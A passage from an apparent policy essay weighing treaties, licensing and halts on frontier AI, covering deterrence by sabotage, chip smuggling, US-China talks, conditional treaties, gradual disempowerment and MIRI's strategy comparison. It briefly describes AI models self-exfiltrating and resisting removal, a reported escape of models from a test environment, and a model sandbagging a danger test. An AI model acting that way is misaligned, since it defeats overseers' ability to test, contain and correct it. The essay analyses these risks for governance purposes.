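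Critics doubt that rivals would know when to strike. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, calls this an "observability problem". Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, and a nuclear attack is hard to miss. Sabotage has to happen before a rival's AI project succeeds, and the decisive advance might be a better algorithm, which wouldn't show up in satellite images. A country that strikes before it is certain could hit an ordinary data centre, but waiting for certainty could leave it too late to stop the project.

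The effects of sabotage may also not last. A developer can keep copies of its weights in several places and resume training elsewhere. In 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but the programme continued, and in June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China do, so an attack on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia could start the war that AI rules are partly meant to prevent. Leaders might refuse to take that risk over a danger they aren't sure about, and a rival who expects them to refuse won't be deterred.

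MIRI's draft treaty also depends on threats of this kind, but it deals with some of the objections. Inspections let an innocent country prove that it is complying, the limits define what counts as a violation, and the parties promise in advance not to retaliate against a justified strike. The promise not to retaliate is the hardest of these to believe. Sabotage could more plausibly support inspections than replace them.

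### Chips and models in late 2026

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smuggling shows how much such controls can miss. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many chips in one place would make a bigger cluster than any in the table above. They are more likely to be scattered among many buyers, but anyone compiling a treaty register would still have to find them without reliable sales records.

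Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented chips are a smaller problem for a treaty than smuggled ones because they are in known data centres that the host country can inspect. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a personal newsletter, that in November the American government and AI companies moved to block smuggling, foreign rentals and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese models.

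China's domestic capacity is much smaller than America's. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. They expect the Chinese centre to stay far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

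The study of the Chinese site is encouraging for verification, since two researchers were able to assess a major foreign data centre without visiting it. But the gap between the United States and China makes negotiation harder. American leaders may think they can win a race and so see little reason to stop, while Chinese leaders may suspect that limits on chip production would make their disadvantage permanent. A limit on training, by contrast, would require a bigger sacrifice from the United States, which would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

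Chinese open-weight models are spreading among American companies. The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two House committees had named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users and called the trend a security risk. The models are cheap and easy to adapt. A treaty couldn't recall models already released, so it could only limit what people do to them next, as MIRI's cap on further training would. Each stronger model that a company publishes before a treaty raises the level of ability that will stay available after it.

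### The diplomacy so far

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft treaty that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. It also noted that António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, already supported an international AI body like the IAEA.

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about accidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.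 These proposals would not require any country to stop training AI systems.

Many governments at the summit also wanted more AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use it on its own terms, and participants proposed regional pools of chips for poorer countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and an AI treaty could encourage countries to join in a similar way, by offering chips in monitored data centres to those that accept the limits.

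Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Without the two leading countries, even strict promises would not have covered most frontier development.

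Besides the channel for AI incidents, the United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. They couldn't agree on a name. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government on an "AI" dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to continue, and it did. In late November, Udinmwen reported the two presidents' agreement on human involvement in military decisions just as Washington was tightening restrictions on Chinese companies.

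Scher and colleagues outline a path to their treaty that starts with joint declarations and chip tracking, followed by secure channels, yearly confidential disclosures about the most powerful systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries have made some declarations and agreed on a channel. The published terms of the September agreement don't mention disclosures or notice of training runs, the first steps that would give inspectors something to check.

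### A treaty that waits for a danger sign

A government can take the danger seriously and still doubt that it needs a treaty now. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the case for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The paper finds that Yudkowsky and Soares argue far more fully that the danger is real than that a treaty is the best remedy or that it should be enacted immediately.

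Governments with such doubts could sign a conditional treaty now and take on its main obligations only when an agreed danger sign appears. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed a version in Time magazine in 2024, under which countries would halt unsafe training once AI came too close to a loss of control. The sign might be that a model in a joint test copies itself to outside computers and resists removal, or that AI can do nearly all the work of an AI laboratory without people.

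A government that doubts the sign will ever appear has little to lose by agreeing to halt if it does. If it puts the chance at 5% and would lose 100 from a halt, its expected loss is only 5. A government that is almost certain the sign will appear expects to lose nearly the full 100, but it also expects the halt to prevent a disaster. The two can therefore sign the same text without first settling who is right.

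An AI that can replace a whole laboratory is frightening but also extremely valuable, so countries would gain most from cheating when the sign appeared and the obligation to halt took effect. Verification can't wait until then, because tracing chips and training inspectors takes years. The parties would have to register clusters and admit inspectors from the start and postpone only the halt. This would burden a sceptic more than postponing everything, but still much less than stopping immediately.

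The parties also have to agree on what counts as the sign. If the wording is loose, one of them could claim that the escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment in July 2026 had already triggered the halt. If the wording is strict, a model might deliberately do badly on the test, or the first clear sign might be a disaster. If the United States and China both have to agree that the sign has appeared, either can block the halt by disputing the evidence.

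The negotiators could reverse that default by requiring both governments to certify every six months that joint tests had found no danger sign. Training above the limit would stop if either government refused or the tests didn't take place. A dispute or a breakdown in relations would then lead to a halt instead of a race. Either country could abuse this power to stop the other's progress, but it would have to stop its own too.

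## Whether full compliance would be enough

If every company, government and army obeyed the rules, the two premises about compliance would be true, but the others could still be false. The rules might not cover every route to extinction, the regulator might miss a dangerous system, and the rules might collapse or create a comparable danger.

### Dangers that obedience leaves in place

A company that releases a dangerous model with the regulator's approval has broken no rule. Even a small chance of such a mistake adds up, because the regulator runs it again with each approval. If it approves five frontier models a year, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one does so within 50 years is

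1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

Better tests and licences that expire would lower this figure. A halt would avoid it, since nobody would be approving new models.

Open-weight models released before the rules take effect also can't be recalled. For now the danger from them is mostly misuse, since none is a superintelligence.

Progress below the threshold could eventually put dangerous models within reach of people who need no licence. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to their book. They write that if research on chips and algorithms continues, people might do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop in ten years.

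The estimates of training efficiency make that believable. A laptop that does 10¹³ useful operations a second would do about 3 × 10²⁰ in a year. Developers would have to cut the compute needed for the earlier example model, 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 380,000-fold to train it on the laptop in that time. That would take 14 years if efficiency improved 2.5× a year and less than six if it improved 10× a year. Small training runs seem to gain much less from better algorithms than large ones do, so the real wait is probably longer, but rules meant to last for decades would still have to deal with training on laptops.

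### The slow transfer of decisions to AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers, and that need weakens as AI takes over the work. People first lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. AI-generated content reshapes culture and may exploit human weaknesses. A bureaucracy run by AI could govern effectively while ignoring voters.

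The process has to go further to cause extinction. Kulveit and colleagues quote an account by Critch and Russell in which automated industries come to sustain an entire economy without people, "which in turn leads to the death of humanity". Presumably people would lose the competition for land, energy and food. This step is much less certain than the job losses, because rich countries already feed many people who don't work, and governments would have to stop caring whether their citizens starve.

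An approval requirement for models would barely affect this process. A hospital might let an approved model schedule operations, a bank might let it decide on loans, and a tax office might let it choose whom to investigate. The regulator could be right to approve the model each time. But if institutions handed models 10% of the decisions people still made every year, people would make only about 35% of the original decisions after ten years and 12% after twenty.

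Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that in such scenarios feedback loops only make things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise and push back, which could slow the process, reverse it or start a major conflict. This is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable. But people push back through strikes, votes and courts, and they would be losing these powers, so opposition has its best chance early. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decreases in human control may be too subtle for anyone to notice in time.

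According to Sienicki and Sienicki, disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. A legislature could therefore protect those means by keeping human judges able to overturn an AI's decisions, making public offices practise working without AI, and guaranteeing people an income that doesn't depend on wages. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly looks for ways that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Stopping the development of more capable models would also help. None of the models Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for an employee, so employers would still need people if progress stopped now.

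### How long the rules would last

If the chance that the rules collapse is 1% each year, the chance that they collapse within *n* years is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 10% over ten years and 39% over fifty.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Collapse within 10 years | Collapse within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |

To keep the chance of collapse below 10% over fifty years, the yearly chance would have to be no more than about 0.2%. Few rules have a record that could support an estimate that low. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, but the treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed 32 years after its signing, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted about 15 months.

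The yearly chance probably wouldn't stay constant. Rules often become harder to repeal once inspectors' careers depend on them and companies have adapted to them, but the temptation to abandon AI rules would grow as training became cheaper.

A collapse could also leave the world worse off than before the rules. If chips kept improving at Epoch AI's rate of 1.49× a year, a dollar would buy 54 times as much computing after ten years. Developers who resumed the race could then scale up very quickly, with less time to notice problems between models. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes training more efficient, but cheaper chips alone could produce much of this scale-up.

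### What the time would be for

A pause only postpones the danger unless people use the time to remove it. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) writes that people could use a global pause lasting decades to research alignment (giving AI systems the goals that people intend) or ways to raise human intelligence. Alternatively, they could strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely.

Suppose each year research has a 5% chance of making superintelligence safe and the rules have a 1% chance of collapsing. The research will then succeed before the rules collapse about five times in six. If the rules also have a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the research will succeed first only about half the time. So a government that wants a pause should fund the research as seriously as it funds inspections.

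The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, sets out a plan for using the time. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Developers publish all their AI research, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and then advance slowly. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time. Nobody can reliably estimate how much time solving it would take, and Barnett and Scher think it could take decades.

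Supporters of delay disagree about whether developers should keep building more capable models during the delay. Such models could do some of the safety research, which matters if the rules are likely to collapse soon. But the regulator would have to judge repeatedly whether the next step was safe, whereas under a halt it would only have to refuse permission. One bad judgement could cause the disaster that the delay was meant to prevent.

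### How soon the rules would be needed

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its AI timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This means roughly that a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone they consider a step short of superintelligence.

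Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, they calculate that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that speedup by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model.

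The group's view has changed a good deal within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts hardly changed in August, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Because the forecast shifted this much on one uncertain estimate, it could shift back. The November update uses several methods, most of which point to 2027 or 2028, but some rely on the same estimate.

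According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection to the group's plan is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so large sacrifices to slow it down aren't justified. That would be a good reason to reject an immediate halt, but it is a weaker reason to delay building the means to enforce one, because building them takes years.

American lawmaking is slow compared with the timelines in the November forecasts. If Congress passed an approval law on 1 July 2027 and left the details to an agency, 240 days of review and public comment would end in late February 2028. Only a statute that prohibited training until the agency was ready, or an emergency order like the one in June 2026, could take effect sooner. An international system would probably take longer. If the forecasts are right, governments need to start with crude prohibitions and refine them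 later.

### Could safety measures make the failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures may be dangerous because they postpone failure until AI is stronger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. For AI, the argument has four premises:

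1. A safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

The first premise is true if the yearly chance of failure never falls below some fixed level above zero, because even a small yearly chance makes failure almost certain over enough years. But the premise is false if the yearly chance falls toward zero quickly enough. For example, if it is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of ever failing is about 19%.

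Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so much. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limit how reliable it can get. Improving it also becomes harder as it approaches perfection, like hitting an ever smaller part of a dartboard, whereas causing damage takes no such precision. Using AI to improve safety doesn't reassure them, because the same abilities can cause harm, and even a brief period in which harm got ahead of safety could be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will keep up with unlimited growth in AI's power, but they apply much less if people stop that growth.

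The third premise supports the conclusion only if an early failure stops development. Suppose AI becomes powerful enough to cause extinction after eight years, and the chance of a serious failure each year is 50% without safety measures and 10% with them. The chance of getting through the first eight years without a failure is then 0.4% without safety measures and 43% with them. If the first failure would persuade people to stop for good, safety measures therefore make extinction much more likely. But if developers carry on after each accident, AI becomes that powerful either way, and the yearly chance of extinction from then on is 50% without safety measures and 10% with them.

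Some evidence supports each possibility. Disasters produced America's strict drug laws, but OpenAI's accident in July 2026 did not stop frontier development. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes each later climb worse too. That doesn't rescue the argument for extinction, because extinction depends on the total chance of a fatal fall on any climb.

A fail-safe rule also differs from chalk because refusing a licence stops the climb, so AI is no more powerful at its first failure than it was when the regulator stopped development. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that their argument might support a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware. The argument is a more serious problem for lenient licensing. They warn that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding and become dangerous sooner, and government approval could easily make it seem safe.

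### Surveillance and tyranny

Rules strict enough to prevent extinction might require a government strong enough to oppress everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that continued invention may produce a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become much stronger. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials, a few people probably would. To stop them, a government might have to watch everybody all the time. Bostrom described a wearable device with cameras and microphones that would allow this, and acknowledged that a tyrant could use the same system.

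Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a ban on superintelligence would add little to the power of governments, which already prohibit dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons. Their proposed treaties would also forbid governments from building superintelligence. Frontier AI currently needs huge numbers of specialised chips, so inspectors could monitor data centres without monitoring ordinary people.

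This reply is convincing for now. Even the strict limit in MIRI's draft treaty applies to clusters that cost about $500,000. But the reply depends on training staying expensive. If people could train a dangerous model on a laptop, AI would resemble Bostrom's easily made bomb, and governments would have to choose between monitoring every computer and accepting the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research on chips and algorithms before that happens. Such a ban wouldn't require monitoring most people's homes, but it would restrict what scientists may study and publish, and a government could abuse that power too.

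Racing ahead could also produce a tyranny. The AI Futures Project warns that if a company aligned superintelligence, a tiny group or even one person might control it and be able to take over the world. Inspecting a few hundred data centres seems much less dangerous, but the inspections would still need limits, such as courts that can hear complaints and more than one country in charge. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of its comparison of strategies acknowledges that preventing the danger means giving fewer parties control over AI. It considers the risk of authoritarian rule relatively low if countries build the system together, but more severe if one country has already won a decisive advantage.

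### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should make society better at withstanding harm instead of keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They think restrictions on access are hard to enforce and create single points of failure, because a flaw in one widely used model affects everyone who relies on it. They would put many defences outside the model, in the systems an attacker would use or target. For example, an email service can block fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

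Resilience covers some of the gaps that approval rules leave. Screening orders for dangerous DNA and cleaning the air in public buildings would provide some protection against an engineered pathogen, even if the attacker used a model that was already public. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on such defences, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Still, a defence that saved even a few isolated communities could be enough to prevent extinction.

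Resilience is much less reassuring against an uncontrolled superintelligence that could respond to each new defence. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that intelligence alone doesn't give a system power, and that people can limit what AI has access to. If they are right about this and about change being slow, a halt would sacrifice a lot to prevent an unlikely danger, but if Lifland and colleagues are right, society may not have time to build the defences.

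Governments can fund pandemic defences and license frontier models at the same time. They do have to choose between wider access and tighter control when a developer wants to publish the weights of a powerful model. Publishing them would give defenders more tools and reduce dependence on a few companies, but it could not be undone.

### The cost of delay

If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it would lead to deaths it could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to six million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to save as many lives. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would lead to 300 million more deaths and would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 3.7 points.

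Someone who agrees with Barnett and Scher about the danger would accept either trade-off, but someone who puts the danger at one in a million would reject both, since eliminating it would save only about 8,200 lives on average. Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay, because extinction would prevent them from existing. But advanced AI might also reduce other risks. If it could remove a 0.01% yearly chance of extinction from pandemics and other causes, a fifty-year delay would add about half a percentage point to the total risk.

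The benefits lost to a delay depend heavily on what the rules still allow. MIRI would permit narrow AI systems that help solve biological and medical problems during a halt. Kokotajlo thinks the world economy could still double every year under the AI Futures Project's slower development. That would be far faster than any growth in history, so it is a poor basis for planning, but even a small part of that growth would make the loss much smaller. Requiring licenses only for the most dangerous systems and quickly clearing the rest would keep more of the benefits than a broad ban.

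### MIRI's four strategies

Barnett and Scher compared four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. Governments could build an "off switch" (the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop AI development everywhere) and would probably use it to impose a long halt. The United States could race to superintelligence in a national project and then try to control AI worldwide. Governments could leave most decisions to companies, which Barnett and Scher call a light touch. Or countries could threaten to sabotage one another's projects.

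| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Harmful lock-in" means the world gets stuck with bad values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements. They favour the off switch and a halt, but they say this approach would slow the benefits from AI and be very hard to put into practice, and they don't consider it a complete strategy.

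The low ratings in the top row apply to a halt that works. A halt that collapsed, or that governments enforced by bombing data centres, would be more dangerous. The off switch is easier to support than the halt, because people who disagree about the danger can agree that humanity should be able to stop. MIRI recommends starting with the off switch if a halt isn't politically possible yet.

An approval requirement could be a step towards the off switch. To enforce it, a government would have to find the large clusters, train inspectors and acquire the legal power to refuse a training run. A halt would also require all three. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks slowing American progress would slow China too, because much Chinese progress builds on American work.

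Alexander warns that if careful developers stop alone while others keep racing, they lose the lead of a few months that they could have spent on alignment research just before superintelligence. His argument is mainly about companies that stop voluntarily. A national licensing law avoids part of the problem by binding every company in the country, but those companies could still lose their lead to a foreign rival if Kokotajlo is wrong about China.

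Governments could also settle for approval rules instead of building an off switch. If a regulator approved nearly every model, the country would be close to the light-touch strategy, but voters and politicians would assume the danger had been dealt with. A government could even use its licensing power to direct companies towards a national project, by approving whatever helped the country stay ahead of China.

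Congress could write the law to make the first outcome more likely. The law would need to let the regulator refuse every application when nobody can show that a system is safe, and require it to keep a register of large clusters that foreign inspectors could later check. It could also instruct the president to seek matching rules abroad, as Sanders and Casar propose. Licensing only the release of finished models would do little to prepare for a halt, because the government would get no practice in finding or stopping a training run.
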